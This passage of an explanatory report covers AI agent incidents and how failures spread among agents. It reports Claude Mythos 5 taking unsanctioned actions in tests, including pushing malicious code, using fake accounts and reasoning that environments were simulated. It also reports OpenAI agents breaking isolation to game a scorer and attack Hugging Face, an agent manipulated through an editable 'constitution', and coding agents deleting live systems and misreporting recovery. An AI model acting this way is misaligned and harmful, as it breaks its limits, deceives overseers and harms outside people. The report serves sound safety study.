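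Resampling is the most useful of the four methods for testing causes because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. But the edited text and invented tool replies may not match how the original environment behaved. Each re-run also starts from a transcript that contains questionable behaviour, so a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing in the same style. The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between conditions. At action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs in one experiment and went ahead with the next step in about 77% in another. The two experiments counted different things, and neither figure is the probability that the original attack would happen.

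Anthropic still trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than the other two methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That trust is a little surprising after July, but it is easier to defend if researchers use the models' words to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by resampling, roughly as the September assessment did.

### The open connection, the models' conduct and the training

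Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. Good evidence suggests that the models' conduct was also necessary, at least for the harmful package. When Anthropic gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step in every re-run, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. With a different model and the same open connection, the package might never have reached the registry. However, this experiment covered only a single turn, and Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time at another point, where the research model began attacking its neighbours.

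Another test shows that fixing the connection would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

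Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the break-ins, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would act in a real system. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested.

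Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late on, whereas the rate should have risen if training had rewarded such reasoning. The researchers found a more specific precedent in about 0.025% of episodes, where Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was simulated. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

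Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. The first version's training included a few exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second version's training left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of such exercises. That model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

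This shows that more boundary training reduces biased reasoning in general, but not that the few early exercises Anthropic dropped would have prevented this attack. Anthropic also suspects that models learn to cross boundaries when flawed training tasks reward cheating. It deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and that version carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. Training on flawed tasks can evidently produce this behavior, but it is still only a hypothesis that it did so in Mythos 5.

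Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models and ordered the tests. In September Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October METR staff published a separate review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

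### Many agents at OpenAI

Each Claude incident involved a model working alone, whereas the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search involved hundreds of agents working together. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test in which agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part to help the group. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which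 the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the incident in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

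Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it should have looked at OpenAI's oversight. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since the panel lists the environment among its three conditions and says that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. But there is more evidence available about the agents than about the company's oversight. METR had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, while its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation. Explanations of why those safeguards failed therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own report.

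## How does one agent's mistake grow as other agents act on it?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face read one another's messages and files, so hundreds of agents could build on one agent's bad idea. Mistakes also build up in a single agent's work, because each step depends on earlier ones.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance that 20 steps all go right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For 100 steps it is 37%, and for 500 it is below 1%. An agent that does well in a short demonstration can therefore fail at most long tasks, even if its accuracy per step stays the same.

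This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Real errors often cluster. Suppose an agent misreads every number on 1% of its tasks and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 99% of its tasks correctly, however long they are. Failures are rarer than with independent errors, but each one is worse because every step is wrong.

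The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it repairs four out of five of its errors before they matter, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error. It then completes 82% of 100-step tasks, the same rate it managed on 20-step tasks without repairs. Such repairs probably help current agents finish week-long tasks despite frequent mistakes. But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices and can still undo. The hospital's misreading could no longer be undone once the supplier had reassigned the vials.

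Errors in an early plan can be especially hard to recover from. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### When an error spreads and when it dies out

In a multi-agent system, a mistake can spread through several agents at once. Suppose the hospital had several agents, and the ordering agent mistakenly wrote "400 vials in stock" in a file they all used. A budgeting agent might then cut next month's purchases, and a ward agent might promise spare vials to another ward. Either could repeat the error in whatever it wrote next.

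Let R be the average number of further agents that adopt the error from each agent holding it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If R is 0.8, the first agent's error leads to 0.8 more adoptions on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is 5 when R is 0.8. It is 20 when R is 0.95, so a small change in how readily agents believe one another can make a large difference when R is close to 1.

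If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the error can keep spreading until it has reached most of the system. It may still die out by chance. If R is 1.5 and the number of new adopters from each agent follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of errors die out. A company that planted one error as a test and saw it disappear would have learned little about whether the next one would spread.

R depends on the language model, how many agents read each output, and how long an error goes uncorrected.

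### An experiment with a planted error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put these factors into an equation. They treat a team of agents as a network and follow one false claim through it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that one of these agents, if it holds the claim, passes it to agent i in a single round. δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks. The first part of the equation counts agents that keep the claim, and the second counts new adopters. An agent is more likely to adopt the claim if it hears it from several sources. If β is 0.37 and two of these agents hold the claim, the chance that agent i adopts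 it in one round is 1 − 0.63², or 60%.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where β is the chance per round that an agent passes the claim to a given reader and δ is the chance per round that it drops the claim. A is a table of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections can amplify the spread. For four agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. An agent holds the claim for about 1/δ rounds and passes it to about βρ(A) others in each, so R, the total number it passes the claim to, is roughly βρ(A)/δ.

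Xie and colleagues studied how an error spreads in six widely used frameworks for running teams of agents. In each, they wrote a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star around a central agent, and two in a mesh where agents broadcast to one another. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

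In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice, and making an agent a reviewer did not reliably stop it. In chain networks, the error spread one agent at a time. In star networks, it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it. In mesh networks, it reached nearly every agent within three rounds.

When Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to these results, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the notice after adopting it. With δ that low, almost any contact is enough for growth. Using the values fitted to the mesh, a team of four would have an R of about 44, which only means that all four would soon hold the error. Xie and colleagues describe their version of R as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. The formula also wrongly predicts no growth in a strictly one-way chain, because ρ(A) is 0 there even though an error can travel from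 one end to the other.

Agents normally trust their instructions, which gave the planted notice an unusual advantage. When the researchers instead put a plainly worded false claim in ordinary messages, it rarely reached the final product. The main exception was one framework working on logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the final product in 46.7% of runs. The first experiment is therefore better evidence of how far an error spreads once agents accept it than of how often they accept one.

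Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends false ones back to the agent that wrote them. It kept the final product free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked. In another set of runs, the filter still checked claims but let false ones reach the next agent. This barely helped, with 3.1% of final products free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no filter.

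### Errors that agents share from the start

Several agents can make the same mistake without passing anything to one another. If they run on the same model and one misreads a stock record, the others may misread it too. Such correlated errors are a problem for any organisation that uses one agent to check another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a separate set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. (Reid and colleagues give the 60% as a result for all of the more than 350 models, but it comes from the smaller set.)

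Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get opinions that are less independent than expected.

Some of this agreement has ordinary explanations. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. In some such cases, the answer key was wrong and the models had agreed on a correct answer. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models would be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random. These are exam results from older models, so the rate for current agents reading stock records could be quite different.

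Checking is much less effective when the checker's errors are correlated with those of the agent it checks. Suppose the hospital adds a second agent to repeat every stock reading, and a person looks into any disagreement. Each agent misreads 5% of records, always by mistaking vials for boxes. An independent checker misreads 5% of the records the first agent got wrong, the same rate as for any other records, while a checker on the same model misreads half of them.

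| Out of 10,000 records | Independent checker | Checker on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Records the first agent misreads | 500 | 500 |
| Records the checker misreads | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that get past both | 25 | 250 |
| Correct readings the checker disputes | 475 | 250 |

The two checkers look identical when tested alone, but in use, the one running on the same model as the agent it checks lets through ten times as many errors. It may still seem better, because it disputes fewer correct readings and gives staff about half as many disagreements to settle (500 instead of 950). The hospital would do better with a different kind of check, such as a rule that rejects any stock figure without a unit.

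The same problem affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The overconfident reviewers of programming work described earlier may have had the same problem, since they ran on the same models as the agents they reviewed.

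### How agents come to agree on something false

When several agents discuss a question or vote on it, their agreement looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this agreement can mislead. The agents may share a model and so start with the same mistake, or they may start with different answers and drift towards whichever seems most popular, because developers train language models to be agreeable. Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers helps with the drift but does little about mistakes that come from a shared model.

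Using different models does not always help either. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had worked on the search for more than eight hours by the time a person stepped in to end it.

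In the spreading model, δ stayed close to zero because the file remained after every correction. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. An agent could then have seen that this file came from Sonnet and contained nothing. Deleting the file might also have worked better than correcting the agents again.

### When later agents remove errors

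Most evidence so far suggests that mistakes grow as other agents act on them, but agents can also correct what they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten subjects, with each agent revising the answers before it. They split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that reference facts supported it less well. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

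They also followed unsupported claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It survived unchanged | 21.3% |
| It became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became stronger | 7.3% |

In the remaining cases, the next agent either changed the claim's meaning or "corrected" something that had been right. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some true material along with the false. A single agent that could consult reference documents made more unsupported claims than the chain but was more accurate overall.

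The improvement from 0.422 to 0.272 probably overstates what revision achieved. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches the average for third agents. The main experiment therefore seems to have always used the models in the same order, ending with the one that made the fewest unsupported claims. A smaller test that varied the order gives a better comparison. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. Reading other agents' work seems to have helped, but by roughly 0.09 instead of 0.15.

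*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some errors fade and others take over. The researchers gave false information to either every agent in a team or only one, then had the team answer questions that required several documents. They tested three models and six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a mesh.

When all the agents received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. None of them had the correct fact, so discussion could not supply it. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the correct material and could outvote or ignore the mistaken one.

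This helps reconcile the results with those of Xie and colleagues, who gave their planted notice to the first agent in the process. Every other agent depended on that agent's work, so the error spread about as widely as one in the shared material would. The two studies also measured different things, since an agent can rely on a false claim and still help the team reach the right answer.

How a team is organised can affect its accuracy after errors are added more than its ordinary test scores suggest. With one of the models, the mesh did better without added errors, answering 38% of questions correctly compared with 34% for a team that passed its work round for feedback. When every agent received an error, the mesh fell to 8% and the feedback team to 28%.

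Fixing the right agent can also undo nearly all of the damage. Yu and colleagues disabled individual agents' functions, which reduced accuracy to about 17%. When they restored the original instructions of one agent, chosen by their method, accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team.

### Working separately or under a coordinator

Many systems divide a job among several agents and combine the results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Each of n agents does one part of the job and gets it wrong with probability p, and any error that survives to the end spoils the result. If nobody checks the parts, the chance of failure is

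1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a coordinator sees every part and catches a share d of the errors, it becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With ten agents, a 5% error rate and no checking, the job fails 40% of the time. One agent doing all ten parts with the same error rate would fail just as often, so the 40% does not show that dividing the job did any harm. Adding a coordinator that catches three errors in four reduces the failure rate to 12%.

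*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found more errors with multiple agents than with one. It compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, giving each system about the same total amount of text to reason with. Errors were 17.2 times as high as with a single agent when agents worked separately, 7.8 times when they all talked to one another, 4.4 times under a coordinator, and 5.1 times when agents had a coordinator and could also talk to one another.

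These factors can be ratios of failure rates only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time, since no system can fail more than 100% of the time. They are more likely based on counts of errors in the traces, many of which may never have affected the result. Dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents also leaves each with less. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents, partly because doubling the size of a team roughly triples the number of turns it takes. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from agents having too little reasoning available rather than from agents misleading one another.

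A coordinator is also a weak point, but the simple model omits this because it assumes that only workers make mistakes. Xie and colleagues tested two star-shaped frameworks, and in both, an error planted in the central agent spread to 100% of the system. An error planted in a worker spread to only 9.7% of the system in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it had to pass through the central agent to reach other workers.

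Whether a coordinator is worth having depends on which agent is likely to make the first mistake. With one coordinator and five workers, all equally likely to err first, the average spread would be 25% to 30%. If the coordinator made half of the first mistakes, it would be 55% to 58%. Coordinators often write the plan that the other agents follow, and Barrak's finding about flawed plans suggests that their work needs more checking than the workers' does.

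Across these studies, adding agents reduced errors when at least one agent could check the work against information the mistaken agent lacked, such as an uncorrupted document or a view of every agent's output. When all the agents worked from the same bad input or treated each other's output as fact, adding more made the results worse or, at best, used more resources for the same result.

### Six agents in a live laboratory

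Benchmarks use short tasks and fixed teams, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents run for two weeks with their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Because of this, and because people prompted most of what the agents did, the cases show what can happen but not how often, so they can't be used to estimate R.

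One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution", a document of rules that he could keep editing. He later added harmful instructions, some of which Ash followed. Ash also sent the document's link to another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too. After the two weeks ended, another researcher posed as Ash's owner, made up an accusation against a named man, and told Ash to spread it. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the accusation, but an agent might simply have forwarded it.

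A harmless instruction can also lead to something nobody wanted. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, and had begun designing a system for coordinating agents. The researchers staged this after an earlier scare, when two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

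The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, showed how agreement can create false confidence even when the agents are right. Both received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same Discord account, where an impostor would also have answered. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although, as Shapira and colleagues point out, both relied on the same flawed check.

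On another occasion, a researcher separately asked the same two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model, so agents that share a model don't always make the same mistake. When they later posted summaries of their work in a common channel, Doug noticed the pattern and warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Doug's warning was unprompted, as was Ash's sharing of the constitution, and a rule against unprompted messages between agents would have prevented both.

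## How do failures spread from one organisation to another?

Doug could warn Mira about the suspicious requests because both agents posted in the same channel. Agents at different organisations usually have no such channel, but a failure can still spread between them without any message. Neighbouring organisations may have to take on work that one organisation drops. Several organisations may depend on one supplier or one model. Their software may react automatically to one another's actions, and a repair may introduce a new fault. Much of the best evidence comes from stock markets, because automated trading went wrong there years before language-model agents existed, and regulators could examine the records.

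### Load that moves to the neighbours

Suppose five machines share a job equally. Each has a capacity of 100 and carries a load of 85. When one fails, the other four must carry 5 × 85 ÷ 4, or about 106 each, so they all fail too. If each had started at 75, the other four would have carried about 94 each and kept running.

In general, if n machines each carry x and one fails, each survivor must carry nx/(n − 1). With a capacity of C, the survivors cope only if

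x ≤ C(n − 1)/n

Five machines with a capacity of 100 each can survive one failure if each carries a load of no more than 80. To survive two failures at once, each would have to stay at or below 60. In a pool of twenty, each machine could carry 95 and the pool would still survive one failure, but only if the failed machine's load spread evenly across the others. If it all went to one neighbour, the limit would be 50 however many machines there were.

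A load of 85 looks safe. Every machine has room to spare, and running at 75 would mean paying for capacity that sits idle on most days. At 85, the group could survive the failure of one machine if somebody turned away 25 units of work, about 6% of the total, before the other machines failed too. A company that owned all five machines could do that. If five companies own one machine each, each company sees only its own load of 85, and none of them can decide whose work to refuse.

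Agents could leave even less time to react. When a medicine wholesaler's system goes down, human buyers phone other wholesalers over the course of the day, who can see demand building. Ordering agents might all switch to the next wholesaler within a minute.

### One supplier or one model

Suppose each of five hospitals loses its ordering system on 1% of days. If each has its own supplier and the failures are independent, all five lose their systems on the same day one day in ten billion. If they share a supplier whose failures stop all five systems, this happens one day in a hundred.

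Sharing cuts the proportion of days when at least one hospital is in trouble from 4.9% to 1%, but on that 1% of days no neighbour can help. A hospital can't tell from its own records whether its failures are shared, because its failure rate is 1% either way.

An organisation may not know that its agents share a model or tools with another organisation's agents. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different organisations to run on the same few commercial models, and an organisation can neither see nor influence another's choice of model unless an agreement requires disclosure. Agents can also share tools. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical public server whose tools many agents use. An attacker who altered one tool could reach agents at dozens of organisations that had never done business with one another.

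AI now writes more of these tools. In research cited by Reid and colleagues, the share of tools with signs of AI authorship on one common type of server rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents that run on the same model may write the same fault into many tools, though AI authorship alone doesn't make a tool faulty.

### Reactions to other reactions

The hospitals' over-ordering is a feedback loop, in which an effect adds to its own cause. The depot's stock figure dropped by 300 vials, agents at other hospitals ordered extra, and their orders lowered the figure again. Suppose the hospitals together order g extra vials for every vial by which the figure falls. If g is below 1, the total fall is

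300(1 + g + g² + …) = 300/(1 − g)

This is the same sum that described an error spreading through a team of agents. The total is 600 vials if g is 0.5 and 1,500 if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the agents keep ordering until the depot is empty.

Suppose each hospital's agent responds to a drop of 300 by ordering only 15 extra vials. With ten such hospitals, g is 0.5. With sixteen it is 0.8, and with twenty it is 1. The loop can therefore become dangerous because more hospitals install the same cautious agent.

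The speed of reordering also matters. If the depot started with 1,200 spare vials and g is 0.8, the seventh round of extra orders empties it. Agents that check the figure every hour would empty the depot in seven hours. Clerks who check once a day would take a week, so the depot would still have about 190 vials on the fourth day, when the pharmacist found her shelf nearly empty. The hourly version is an example of tight coupling, a connection that leaves little time or slack to stop a fault before it reaches the next part.

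Automatic reactions can also settle into a harmful pattern without a crash. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms could not communicate.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the sequence of events from a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The times are Eastern.

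1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price was falling rapidly.
3. At 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
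4. When trading resumed, the E-mini stabilised and began to recover.
5. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
6. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) draws attention to the program's rule of selling 9% of recent trading volume. The program's selling raised that volume, which made it sell faster. This loop was probably not strong enough to cause the crash alone. To sustain it, each contract sold would have had to lead to more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, did pass contracts rapidly among themselves, but other investors were selling too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*,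 sellers with a longer-term interest in the market sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, more than twice as many as the program.

FOW also reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. Its selling was therefore not enough to push the price down when buyers were present. The regulators concluded that the fund's order had triggered the crash, but they also blamed how programs reacted to one another. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes their warning that such interaction can quickly erode liquidity, the supply of orders to trade against.

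This happened even though the high-frequency traders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, compared with an order for 75,000. Their usual limits on holdings made sense for each firm but were far too low for the market as a whole.

The account of the causes has changed since 2010. The regulators' joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader, but in 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year.

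### Knight Capital's repair

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to events that began nine years earlier.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

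When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a way to determine when to stop. That server and others made over four million trades from 212 customer orders, about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This attempted repair caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Removing the newest change was a reasonable thing to try, given what the staff knew.

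Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's system also sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". They could have served as a warning, but staff did not normally read messages of that type. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

The SEC blamed missing controls and said that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when a system still using test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that system without asking what else might send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access.

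The fault spread beyond Knight through prices. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors paid too much and others got a bargain.

### Agents that work on live systems

Coding and operations agents have already caused outages. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin said that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

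In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people at the company, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December. Engineers had let it make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in part of China.

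The two accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it, so it probably would not have happened without both. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented it. But a person with the same permissions might well have tried something milder first, so the agent's choice still needs an explanation.

Neither incident set off a chain of failures at other companies, as far as the public accounts show. Such a chain could become more likely as companies let agents handle emergencies. Reid and colleagues mention a Microsoft agent that responds to faults across an organisation's systems and a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra, in which agents detect outages and move critical applications to healthy hardware.

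In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) responds to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should deal with faults first and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects such agents to succeed in many cases and then fail badly in one. He worries that an agent won't recognise that it is stuck, and will try a repair, make things worse and try again. When people arrive, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

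This is a forecast, but Knight's staff made the same kind of mistake without any agents. It also fits the evidence that agents overestimate their chances of success. A company could reduce the danger by limiting an agent to reversible repairs and making sure a person can switch it off without its help.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, many people suspected that AI had caused a series of failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists these failures with the explanations given at the time.

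| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further detail |
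| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The US government said there was "zero" indication of a link or of an attack, and the companies said much the same. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. Increased attention can make seven failures in a week look more like a pattern than they are, since trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website would rarely make national news in a quiet week.

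The NSA's case is the most closely connected with AI, though the connection is indirect. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had left some systems unable to restart, including at the NSA. His account and the agency's could both be true if staff installed the patches during planned maintenance. In that case, AI contributed by finding a real flaw, and patching it caused the outage.

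The rush to patch was a result of shared dependence. When thousands of organisations use the same programming language, they all learn of a flaw at once and patch at about the same time. Waiting to test a patch is also risky, because attackers use AI to study new patches and work out which flaws they correct, according to a Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Organisations therefore have less time to test each patch just when more patches are arriving.

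### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects others. If a system is only complex, operators have time to work out what is happening, and if it is only tightly coupled, they can prepare for the failures they expect. When a system is both, small faults will sooner or later combine faster than anyone can follow.

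Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each adds new connections that can fail.

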